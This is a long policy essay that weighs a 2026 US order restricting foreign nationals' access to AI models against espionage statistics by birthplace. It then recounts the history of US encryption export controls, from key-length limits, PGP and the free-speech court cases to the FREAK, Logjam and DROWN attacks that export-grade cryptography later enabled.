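Using leverage also weakens it. Koopman writes that the June shutdown exposed Britain's dependence on a few American companies and raised fears of a "kill switch". Such fears give governments a reason to pay for alternatives, and Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer Chinese open-source models. Testing is a particularly poor bargaining chip, because the United States also loses the results of any tests it prevents.

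### Is citizenship a good guide to risk?

The case for barring all foreign nationals also depends on the premise that a person's citizenship helps predict the risk they pose. Some evidence supports this. In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, Nowrasteh (2021) counted 1,485 people whom the authorities had identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad and 583 in the United States. In an average year, the authorities identified about one in 2.2 million foreign-born people as a spy and one in 13.1 million native-born Americans, so the foreign-born rate was about six times as high.

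Among foreign-born people, the rate of identified spies varies enormously by country of birth. Nowrasteh divided each country's share of the spies by its share of the population. A result of 1 means that the authorities identified people born there as spies in proportion to their numbers.

| Country of birth | Share of spies divided by share of population |
|---|---|
| Iran | 54 |
| China | 16 |
| Russia | 13 |
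| South Korea | 3 |
| Australia | 0.7 |
| United States | 0.5 |
| Germany | 0.5 |
| Canada | 0.3 |
| Japan | 0.2 |
| United Kingdom | 0.2 |
| France | 0.1 |

On these figures, people born in Britain, Canada, Japan or France were less likely than native-born Americans to be identified as spies. Country of birth is informative mainly because it separates places like Iran from places like Canada, but Lutnick's June order treated citizens of both the same way.

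Spies are so rare that even large differences in risk don't make nationality a good filter (the base-rate problem). Suppose that for every spy the authorities identify, another 99 escape notice. About one in 22,000 foreign-born people would then be a spy in any year. A company would expect one spy every 22 years among 1,000 foreign-born employees, compared with one every 131 years among 1,000 native-born employees. Excluding all foreign-born staff would reduce the risk, but nearly everyone excluded would be innocent. Spies probably target AI companies more than most employers, so the rates there could be higher.

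Nowrasteh concludes that the danger from foreign-born spies justifies excluding people who pose a known threat, but not broad measures such as a ban on immigration from China.

### Problems with the conviction data

The figures for friendly countries can understate the risk of spying because Nowrasteh's estimate of the foreign-born population includes short-term arrivals as well as residents. A British tourist who spends a week in Florida therefore lowers the British rate. If about 60% of the people in the British figure were visitors with no real chance to spy, the rate for the rest would match the American one, and that share is plausible for a country that sends many tourists. The data therefore can't show that Britons are safer than Americans, though they give little reason to think Britons are much more dangerous.

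Nowrasteh also used a broad definition of spying. Of the 1,485 people, 815 had broken the law on arms exports, and 281 of those had supplied people in Mexico, probably drug cartels or other criminals. Leaving out all 815 lowers both rates, but the foreign-born rate is still about five times the native-born rate. Many of the Iranians in the data had violated the American embargo on Iran, whereas sending the same goods to an ally may be legal.

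Investigators also find more spies from the countries they watch most closely. Nowrasteh's data include 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. Chinese espionage may have grown that much, but investigators were also paying more attention to it. Prosecutors may also choose not to charge spies from friendly countries. Nowrasteh notes that they rarely prosecuted Israeli spying in the mid-1990s, although the government believed it was significant.

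These data also record where people were born, while export law depends on citizenship and permanent residence. The two are easy to confuse. Chow wrote that the June order extended to Anthropic's "foreign-born employees", but a naturalised American could legally keep using the models. Nowrasteh mentions an Iranian-born man who tried to send Iran material about military jet engines, but he was a US citizen, so a citizenship rule would not have stopped him.

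*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 67 who began after 1989, 44 were born in the United States and 23 were naturalised, so the June order would have let all of them keep their access. The study leaves out foreigners by design, so it can't show whether citizens are safer than foreigners.

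At least 37 of the 67 held a security clearance when they began spying, so official vetting misses some spies too. The most common motives in this group were money, at 28%, and divided loyalties, at 22%. On a broader count, 30 of the 67 had divided loyalties, and 13 of those 30 were born in the United States. Nowrasteh found that 65 of the 276 people who spied for China were native-born Americans.

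Both studies leave out most of the people the June order affected, because they live abroad. Nowrasteh counted only spies who had been on American soil, and Herbig counted only Americans. For users abroad, location may matter more than citizenship, since a government can pressure anyone within its borders, including an American.

### A head start or a bar on foreigners?

The arguments support different policies.

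| Argument | A few weeks of US-first access | A bar on all foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Secure American systems first | Some support, if allied access adds risk | No support once systems are patched |
| Fewer holders, fewer leaks | Strongest before release | Supports fewer holders of any nationality |
| Allied tests can go wrong | Little support, because a delay doesn't make a test safer | No support |
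| One exemption leads to others | Some support for treating allies alike | No support for barring foreign staff of American firms |
| Access is leverage | Little support, because a short delay is a weak threat | Supports pressure on governments, not on individuals |

The first two arguments reasonably support giving the US access first, provided the delay for allies is short and the government uses that time to patch systems. Neither justifies barring all foreign nationals. The leverage argument could support excluding a foreign government for longer, but a British engineer in San Francisco can't offer Washington a concession, and excluding her mainly hurts her American employer.

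The best defence of the June order is that officials believed they faced an urgent danger, and export control was a power Commerce could use within a day. That power covers foreign persons, so the order did too, even though citizenship was a poor guide to the danger. This might excuse a crude rule for a few days, but Lutnick could have exempted particular organisations in his first letter, as he did two weeks later.

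## Why were encryption export controls hard to enforce?

The United States had tried to keep software from foreigners before Lutnick's June order. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the early Cold War until December 1996, the State Department treated most encryption products as munitions. Until January 2000, what a company could export depended on the length of the key.

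The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. In a statement quoted in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official warned that encryption could hide the messages of foreign armed forces, terrorists and drug smugglers. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress requested, identifies two aims behind the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials knew they could not stop for ever. The other was to let officials watch and influence what companies built, since every exporter needed their permission.

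### The Munitions List

The United States had two export lists. The State Department ran the Munitions List, which covered goods such as tanks, body armour and radar. The Commerce Department ran a list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Until 1983 the Munitions List also covered every encryption product. Over the next decade the government moved some to the Commerce list, including products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering. Most products that kept information secret stayed with the State Department.

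Which department handled a licence mattered a great deal to sellers. The State Department could take as long as it liked and refuse a licence on very general grounds. Commerce had 120 days, needed specific grounds to refuse, and had to consider whether foreigners could buy something equivalent elsewhere. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) points out that getting a munitions licence from State could take longer than companies allowed for buying even a major computer system. The exporter also had to name the final customer, and a manufacturer that sold through shops and resellers often didn't know who that was.

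Officials made exceptions for certain organisations and purposes, but the boundaries were unclear. Foreign branches of American firms could usually get a licence for strong encryption, as could banks of any nationality. Products for use in Canada generally needed no licence. The National Research Council heard about a multinational company whose customer support offices in China were broken into. The intruders apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the exception for American-controlled firms did not easily cover it.

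Officials also had to separate military from civilian encryption, and they tried to do it by strength, much as a gun law might use calibre. Diffie and Landau consider this much harder for encryption than for guns, because a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

### What key length means

In 1992 the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick export approval for products that used either of two RSA algorithms (scrambling procedures) with keys of 40 bits or less. Companies then made export-grade encryption, which they deliberately weakened so that they could sell it abroad.

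An encryption key is a string of bits, each either one or zero, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. If the algorithm has no other weakness, an attacker has to try the keys one after another in a brute-force search, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

The table shows how long it takes to try every key at two speeds. The slower is the speed of a single computer that a student used in January 1996, and the faster is roughly the speed of a machine built in 1998 to search for keys. On average, an attacker finds the key in half the time shown.

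| Key length | Possible keys | At 830,000 keys a second | At 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

The table includes 56-bit keys because the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified information, used them. The 16 extra bits make a search 65,536 times as long as for a 40-bit key. Brute force is hopeless against 128-bit keys, since a machine a million times as fast as the 1998 machine would still need about 120 trillion years.

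The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit on exported encryption keys and thought the number was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that the compromise pleased either side. In 1992 a personal computer could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month, but product plans and staff records have to stay secret for much longer.

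But even weak encryption could seriously hamper an intelligence agency if enough people used it. The agency intercepts far more messages than it can store, so its equipment has to select which ones to record within a fraction of a second, and it can't do that if the messages are unreadable. The 12 seconds in the table would be quick enough for an analyst with one message from a known target, but far too slow for sorting millions of messages. This is why the government cared about ordinary commercial products as well as those that foreign armies might buy.

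### One browser in two versions

The rules did not limit the encryption that Americans could buy and use at home, so a company could make a strong product for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. Netscape did this with its web browser, Navigator. In early 1996 it sold a boxed version in the United States and Canada that normally used 128-bit keys with American servers. People abroad could download the version it offered over the internet, so Netscape limited that version to encryption weak enough for easy export.

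Far more Americans used the downloaded version of Netscape than the boxed one, because it was much more convenient. Export controls therefore left most of Netscape's American users with the weak encryption too. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many not to bother.

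Other companies had good reasons to make only the weak version. Writing a second version cost relatively little, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting it cost much more, and American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Diffie and Landau add that if a company sold a stronger version in America, its foreign customers could see they were getting second best.

The State Department and the NSA treated a product with a slot where customers could insert their own encryption as if it already contained encryption, although the regulations didn't mention such products. Sellers generally accepted this practice. Without it, they might have avoided the export controls by leaving encryption out and letting customers add it.

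Some distributors removed more encryption than the rules required. Kerberos used encryption to check the identity of people logging in to a network, and could also encrypt their messages. Products that only checked identity qualified for easy export, but most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the encryption code to be safe, including the part that the identity check needed. As far as the National Research Council knew, nobody had asked for a formal decision on a version that kept only the identity check.

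### Breaking the permitted keys

Between 1995 and 1998, researchers and campaigners showed in public how little protection short keys gave.

| Date | Who | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | Damien Doligez, INRIA, France | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1996 | A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 40-bit | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
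| January 1997 | Ian Goldberg, University of California, Berkeley | 40-bit | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| July 1998 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group | 56-bit | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |

Doligez was answering a public challenge, for which someone had filled in Netscape's online order form with an invented name and address, sent it in the browser's "secure" mode and published the encrypted message. He found the key after trying slightly more than half of the possible keys, averaging about 800,000 a second across the network. He noted that many people had access to that much computing power, and concluded that the exportable system could not keep out amateurs.

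About half a year later, the MIT student matched the speed of that network with one computer. A year after that, Goldberg's search took less than a fiftieth of the time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation then broke a 56-bit key, the length the government had chosen for its own files. Two months later, officials relaxed the rules for 56-bit products, but by then many customers wanted 128 bits.

These demonstrations were damaging because they involved products that complied with the export rules. Regulators could make a company ship 40-bit encryption, but customers who cared about security now had good reason to distrust it and look for something stronger. The searches also exposed a flaw in the limit, which fixed the number of bits and so permitted less security every year as computers got faster.

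### Copying: PGP and Phil Zimmermann

In the early 1990s Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. The program appeared on the internet, and Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation. According to Diffie and Landau, a federal grand jury spent more than a year on the case before dropping it without explanation.

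Customs officers can stop a crate of encryption machines at a port, but they can do little about software, because a disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other disk, and the program can also travel over a telephone line. Copies are perfect and cost almost nothing, so a single copy of PGP abroad could supply everyone who wanted one without another border crossing. Convicting Zimmermann might have frightened other programmers, but it would not have brought any copies back. The National Research Council also mentions the argument that the hostile governments of most interest to American intelligence were the most likely to pirate American software.

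The government had less influence over people who gave their programs away than over companies that sold them, because people who gave programs away had no foreign sales to lose. Netscape, by contrast, needed foreign customers and had to stay on good terms with the officials who approved its exports.

Open-source software, whose source code is shared freely, made this problem worse. Diffie and Landau argue that the rules assumed a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer, while volunteers in many countries were writing programs together. If an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, programmers elsewhere could add it. Companies could also sell a program's code without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which would add the encryption and resell the product from abroad. This seems to have been entirely legal.

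### The same code in a book

MIT's university press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. The publisher set it in a typeface designed for scanners so that readers could easily turn the pages back into a computer file. The government did not contest the implied claim that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the book. Diffie and Landau suggest that this had something to do with the end of the Zimmermann investigation, which is plausible, but the grand jury never confirmed it.

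The engineer Philip Karn challenged the distinction between paper and disk. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed its permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code for several algorithms printed in its fifth part. On 2 March the department replied that the book was outside its jurisdiction. A week later Karn asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department classified the diskette as a munition. Both his appeals within the department failed, the second in June 1995, and he sued.

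In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List, which left only Karn's constitutional claims. Richey assumed, for the sake of argument, that source code was speech. But he found that the government was controlling the diskette because it would help foreign intelligence targets hide their messages, not because the government disapproved of any idea in the code. He therefore applied a more lenient test, which the rule passed.

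Karn argued that the restriction was pointless because the algorithms were already available abroad. Richey refused to examine this, saying the president had made a foreign policy judgement that courts were not equipped to second-guess. He also found it rational to treat the book and the diskette differently, since Karn admitted that the printed code took more time and effort to use.

An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, and Karn began a second round under new regulations.

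Richey's point about effort holds for one reader with one book, but it is much weaker when files can be copied, because only one person abroad had to type or scan the code before everyone else could have it. Under the paper exemption, foreign users therefore needed someone to do a few days or weeks of work only once. Richey had to decide only whether the rule was lawful, not whether this made it futile.

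Officials knew that the exemption for print left a gap in the controls. When the Commerce Department took over regulation of most encryption exports in December 1996, it kept the exemption but reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan. That left it unclear whether a book like MIT's could legally be exported.

### Foreign students and published research

Under the deemed-export rule, describing software aloud to a foreign national in the United States counted as an export. Posting encryption software online also counted, unless the author took adequate precautions to keep people abroad from obtaining it. An academic with a personal web page had no easy way to take such precautions, and Anthropic, with far greater resources, faced a similar difficulty in 2026. The Commerce Department's usual exceptions for published software, teaching materials and basic research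 did not apply to encryption software.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The ACLU of Ohio, whose lawyers argued his appeal, says in its summary *Junger v. Daley* that he feared the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to the class. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify his materials, and it decided that four of his five programs were controlled. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained controlled code.

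Junger lost in the trial court, which did not regard encryption source code as expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They added that national security could still outweigh the right to publish it, but that the evidence so far did not settle whether it did. They sent the case back to the trial court to consider under the newest rules.

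Daniel Bernstein's case went further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper and in source code that filled less than four printed pages. He later added instructions in plain English. Snuffle was partly a political argument about the rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn a piece of data into a short fingerprint. Bernstein wanted to show that anyone could build encryption from a hash function. His code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied one.

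Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish. It told him he needed a licence for all three items, including the academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and four months later the department announced that the paper had not needed a licence.

The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. She then struck down the State Department's rules and, later, the Commerce Department's. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the majority thought this standard hardly constrained them. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, but the president had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court. The majority concluded that the rules unconstitutionally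 required people to get permission before publishing.

The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that its practical use does not remove its protection as speech. The majority expressed no view on object code, the form in which most customers received their software. According to the majority, the dissenting judge treated sharing code as conduct and thought programmers too rarely used it to express ideas.

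The majority also found that some people in the field were censoring themselves. Junger had declared that he held back some of his work for fear of breaking the rules. The example quoted in the opinion is less convincing, because it concerns companies that avoided criticising the officials who handled their licences.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's case so that a larger panel could rehear it, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein continued his challenge until 2003, when Patel ruled that he no longer had standing to sue, according to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a case summary in the Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases. The three lawsuits left the constitutional question open, but they showed that a rule meant for products could also reach a lecture or a web page, and that enforcing it there meant defending it in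 court against professors' free speech claims.

Diffie and Landau describe the export controls on encryption products as the government's fallback once it realised that it could not control research. An NSA employee once warned a professional engineering society, unofficially, that a conference talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography might break export law. Public-key cryptography, then a new technique, lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Stanford consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead, as the National Research Council recounts. The NSA then hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment.

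### What the controls achieved

The government could admit most of these failures and still defend the policy, because it had never expected to stop everyone from using strong encryption. If most people abroad used software with weak encryption or none, intelligence agencies could keep reading most of what they intercepted.

The National Research Council agreed that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption around the world and clearly reduced foreign sales of American products with encryption. American companies accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in, so foreign products had not yet done much to replace the American ones.

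Encryption was more likely to be used if it was built into the software people already had. Probably hundreds of thousands of people could have downloaded a separate encryption program from the internet, but using one was a nuisance, and businesses were reluctant to rely on software that had no established company behind it. PGP, one such program, could therefore spread freely among enthusiasts while most office email remained unencrypted. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, agree that they were remarkably effective at reducing the use of encryption, including inside the United States.

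It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could buy it without legal limits. The National Research Council thought the export rules and low awareness of security had probably both contributed. The American figures can't be used to separate these two causes, because the rules had also weakened the products Americans used.

The controls were least effective against the most important intelligence targets. Some of the foreign governments that American intelligence wanted to monitor already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. Major powers generally developed their own encryption, which limits on American exports could not take away. The policy mainly affected people who did not particularly want strong encryption and used whatever came with their software. Intelligence agencies did learn things from those people's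 messages, but so could any criminal or foreign spy who intercepted them.

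## Did encryption controls move work abroad and leave weaker security behind?

Critics of the encryption controls said that foreign programmers and companies took over work Americans could have done, and that the weakened products left their users open to attack. The evidence for weaker security is much stronger than the evidence that work moved abroad.

### How many products came from abroad?

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. They started from a database that the security company Trusted Information Systems had kept since 1993, then searched the web and asked for tips on mailing lists. The total had grown by 149 since December 1997. Britain made 139 of the products and Germany 104. At least 167 products used algorithms that allow much longer keys than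 the 56 bits of DES.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group campaigning against the controls, paid for part of the study. The growth is also less impressive than it first appears in some countries. Mexico went from one product to six because the researchers found a single company that made five.

A long list of products doesn't show that they were good or widely used. The National Research Council had looked at an earlier version of the same database, whose keepers had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of them. The brochures alone revealed serious weaknesses, such as a British program that accepted a one-character key and an Israeli product with a vendor-supplied "super-password". But the Council had no reason to think that American specialist products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues judged the quality comparable.

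Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products, 546 of them foreign. Germany had 112 and Britain 54. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for suggestions, then searched Wikipedia lists and app stores. They stress that the list is incomplete. Very few products from 1999 were still on it.

Comparing the two periods gives a rough test of whether the controls caused foreign development. In December 1997 the older database held 963 American products and 656 foreign ones (41% foreign). The United States relaxed the controls in January 2000, and in the 2016 survey the foreign share was 63%. If the controls had been the main reason foreigners wrote encryption software, that share should have fallen, so there is no sign that foreign work depended on American restrictions. The exact change means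 little because the two teams searched in different ways. Schneier and colleagues note that computer science courses had spread and that programmers could easily get ready-made encryption code.

They also write that the 1999 survey showed the controls "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world. That claim goes too far, because Hoffman and colleagues counted the products that existed under the controls, and nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

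### What did American companies lose?

The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the market the controls affected to within a factor of 100. Its estimates ranged from several hundred million dollars a year, counting only specialist security products, to many tens of billions, counting every product that might usefully include encryption.

Trade groups gave widely varying figures. The Software Publishers Association cited $160 million in known losses for 1993, while the Business Software Alliance estimated the same year that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. One company said it had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES to a foreign firm. National security officials thought such claims were considerably overstated.

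The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a lost sale. If a German manufacturer buys an office system with strong encryption from a German supplier, an American rival may have lost the sale because of its weak encryption, its price or both, and the manufacturer may not say which. If encryption was the reason, the rival lost the revenue from the whole system, although encryption was a small part of it. And if the manufacturer expected licensing trouble and never invited an American bid, the American company would not know it had lost a sale.

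Even an accurate total of lost sales would overstate the harm to the American economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains that the national cost is the lost gains from trade, which are usually a fraction of the lost sales. The people and money that would have gone into the blocked product can go into something else.

The National Research Council gave only a minimum estimate of a few hundred million dollars a year. It did not think that amount was enough to decide the policy, but it expected the amount to grow, perhaps very quickly.

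### Encryption work outside the United States

The best-known foreign project began in Australia in 1995, when Eric Young, later joined by Tim Hudson, started writing SSLeay, a free version of the software that encrypts connections between browsers and websites. Because it came from Australia, American export rules did not stop users elsewhere from getting it at full strength. At the end of 1998, other programmers turned it into OpenSSL, which became one of the most widely used encryption libraries in the world.

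OpenBSD is a free operating system that Theo de Raadt ran from Calgary. Canadian rules let the project distribute it worldwide with strong encryption built in. The project had people outside the United States write the encryption code, while Americans worked on other parts.

Mark Shuttleworth founded Thawte in South Africa in 1995. It sold web-server software with full-strength encryption to customers outside the United States, and then digital certificates, which let a browser check that a website is genuine.

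Some American companies arranged for foreigners to develop encryption software. In 1996 RSA Data Security announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists who would write new software. The National Research Council thought this software might be stronger than the products Americans could easily export. In January 1999 RSA also opened an Australian subsidiary and hired the two programmers who wrote SSLeay.

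A company that moved encryption work abroad had a reason to keep its American staff off the project. A large American bank told the Council that if a US citizen worked on its encryption software in England, the software might fall under American export rules. American engineers could therefore lose jobs because of the controls, even in foreign offices.

Germany's Brokat, which started in 1994 and sold internet banking software, is the clearest commercial success. German banks could get only weak encryption in the browsers from Netscape and Microsoft, so Brokat supplied a stronger layer on top. According to a government advisory committee whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprint, Brokat soon had half of the European internet banking market and enough American customers to justify a 20-person office in the United States. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, but Brokat had used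 it to win customers, who then bought other things.

### Would foreigners have done this work anyway?

Few people would have needed Brokat's stronger encryption layer if the export controls had let Netscape ship its strong browser everywhere. The same is true of WebSecure, a product from the Irish and British company Baltimore Technologies that rerouted export browsers' traffic through a program with 128-bit encryption. RSA's Australian office is also hard to explain without the controls.

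The other cases are more doubtful. Young, de Raadt and Shuttleworth worked in Australia, Canada and South Africa because they lived there, and programmers like them would probably have written security software under any American policy. The controls gave them customers and kept American competitors and helpers away. Foreign programmers also had an advantage because the patent on the RSA algorithm applied only in the United States. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, expected researchers abroad to gain further opportunities as patents on strong American algorithms expired, and those patents would have expired with or without export controls.

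Foreign companies also did well in the United States, where American companies could sell encryption of any strength. The controls gave foreign companies no direct help there, so they must have had something else to offer. Israel's Check Point, the largest seller of firewalls, which filter a network's traffic, had 23% of the market on 1997 figures. In early 1999, 45% of its revenue came from the United States. NASA and the US Air Force bought from Finland's Data Fellows.

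Other countries also controlled encryption exports. A 1996 study by the US Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found some controls in every major producing country. In early 1998 the Swedish company Idonex published a ruling from its government that allowed it to export 40-bit encryption over the internet but not 128-bit.

American firms kept their lead, despite fears that they would lose it. The Commerce Department and NSA study found that they still dominated the world software market. In their 2016 survey, Schneier and colleagues counted 304 encryption products from the United States, nearly three times as many as from Germany, and wrote that the United States also made the most widely used ones. VeriSign, an American company, bought Thawte in December 1999.

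Supporters of the displacement argument can reply that more work would have moved abroad if Washington had not relaxed the rules when it did. The National Research Council had warned that once a company builds its systems around a foreign product, it may not switch back, even to a better American one. That risk was real, but the Council also wrote that ending the controls would not by itself ensure foreign markets for American encryption products. On this evidence, the controls pushed some projects abroad and gave foreign firms a few profitable niches, but did not displace the industry as a whole.

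### Lotus Notes in Sweden

Lotus Notes, an email and document-sharing program made by an IBM subsidiary, was popular with large organisations. Its makers did not want to sell foreign customers a product with 40-bit keys, so they negotiated an unusual compromise with the NSA and announced it in January 1996.

Both the American and the export version used 64-bit keys. The export version encrypted 24 of those bits with the NSA's public key and sent the result along with the message. Only the NSA had the private key needed to recover the 24 bits, so it had to search for only the other 40, while anyone else who intercepted the message had to search for all 64.

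Having to guess those 24 bits makes the search about 17 million times as long. At the speed of the key-search machine built in 1998, the NSA would need at most 12 seconds to find a message's key, and another attacker would need up to six and a half years. *Only NSA can listen, so that's OK* (2007) explains that users could not just delete the extra field, because the recipient's software checked that it was present and correct.

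The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported the arrangement on 18 November 1997. According to the translation that Metzger (1997), in *RISKS 19.52*, forwarded to a cryptography mailing list, the Swedish users included the 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax agency employees and staff at the defence department. Neither the department's head of data security nor the director of parliament had known about it. The director objected that parliament handled sensitive information about Sweden's interests.

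Each message carried part of its own key in a form that the NSA could read. Lotus did not hand over a collection of customers' keys, so the newspaper was slightly wrong to describe them as "deposited" with the American government, though the difference hardly mattered to a Swedish official.

Kaufman (1999), writing from Iris, which developed Notes for Lotus, was annoyed by the coverage. He pointed out that Lotus had issued a press release and that he had described the design in a public talk. He argued that customers abroad got encryption as secure against the American government as any that companies could legally export, and more secure against everyone else.

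Kaufman was right on both points. The trade press had covered the deal at the time, in *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (1996), and a criminal or a Russian spy would have found the Notes export version much harder to break than an ordinary 40-bit product. But the people in Stockholm who were responsible for the system did not hear about the announcement, which was made at an American security conference. An engineer who signed as Adam later found the NSA's key inside the program, under the name "Big Brother".

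The comparison with 40-bit products leaves out another weakness in the design, which is that one private key protected the 24 bits in every exported copy. Anyone who stole that key could reduce the search for any message from those copies to 40 bits. Lotus could not tell the newspaper which American authorities had access or what rules they followed. The security chief of SKF, a Swedish manufacturer, complained that the Americans acted as if no crooks worked in their own agencies. About 60 Swedish companies answered a business federation's survey on the subject, and they absolutely did not want keys held in the United States.

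Svenska Dagbladet documented harm to a friendly government, which learned from the newspaper that its parliament and tax agency had been using an email system the NSA could read. The newspaper did not show that the NSA had read any Swedish email.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports and the website's server picks one. In the 1990s the designers of this system included weak, export-grade methods so that American servers with strong encryption could still connect with exported browsers that had only weak encryption. Those methods stayed in the software after the rules changed, because administrators usually left old options switched on for old browsers. They assumed that two modern computers would never choose a weak method.

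In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan, of the French research institute INRIA, and his colleagues showed how an attack called FREAK could force some browsers and servers to use RSA keys of 512 bits, the limit set by the export rules. RSA keys need to be much longer than the 40-bit keys used to scramble messages, because an attacker can break an RSA key by splitting a large number into its prime factors, without trying every key.

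The attacker has to sit between the browser and the server, for example by controlling a wireless network. When the browser asks for ordinary RSA, the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA. The server sends back a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of a bug, even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker factors the key and can then read or change all traffic between the two. Factoring cost about $100, according to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016). It took hours, but many servers kept using the same weak key until someone restarted them, so the attacker could factor it in advance.

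Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) lists the NSA and White House websites and the FBI's public tip page among them. Most of the affected servers belonged to networks that deliver other companies' web pages, so a few large operators could fix millions of them quickly. The share fell to 6.5% within a week.

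The second attack, Logjam, targeted Diffie-Hellman, a different method in which two computers agree on a secret by exchanging numbers calculated from a large prime. The export rules had limited the prime to 512 bits. The fault was in the design of the system, not in particular browsers. The server's signed reply did not identify which method the server had chosen, so a browser could not tell an export-grade answer from a normal one and could protect itself only by refusing short primes.

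In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues report that after about a week of calculations for each prime, they needed about a minute to break a connection that used it. Two primes were enough to cover 92% of the vulnerable popular sites. Programmers had added the more common one to the Apache web-server software in 2005, although nobody had needed export-grade encryption since the United States relaxed its rules five years earlier.

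### DROWN

The third attack, in 2016, worked even when the browser was up to date and had no bug. Netscape introduced version 2 of SSL, its system for secure connections, in 1995 and replaced that version within a year. Modern browsers no longer used it, but Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) found in *DROWN* that 17% of secure web servers still supported it. Many servers used the same private key for the old version and the new one.

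An attacker records about 1,000 modern connections to a server. She then alters the encrypted messages that set up their keys and sends them to the server through the old system, roughly 40,000 times. With an export-grade method, only 40 bits of the old system's key are secret, so she can try every possibility and compare the results with the server's reply. This tells her a little about the message the server decrypted. After enough attempts she can read one of the recorded connections, which might contain a password. The researchers did this in under eight hours with $440 of rented computing power.

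The attack threatened many servers that had switched off the old system, some because they shared a key with a mail server still running it. A faster version exploited a programming error that was in OpenSSL from 1998 to early 2015, so OpenSSL, a free library descended from SSLeay, also contributed to the problem.

| Attack | All secure web servers | Servers with trusted certificates | Secure sites among the top million domains |
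|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam, March 2015 | not given | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |

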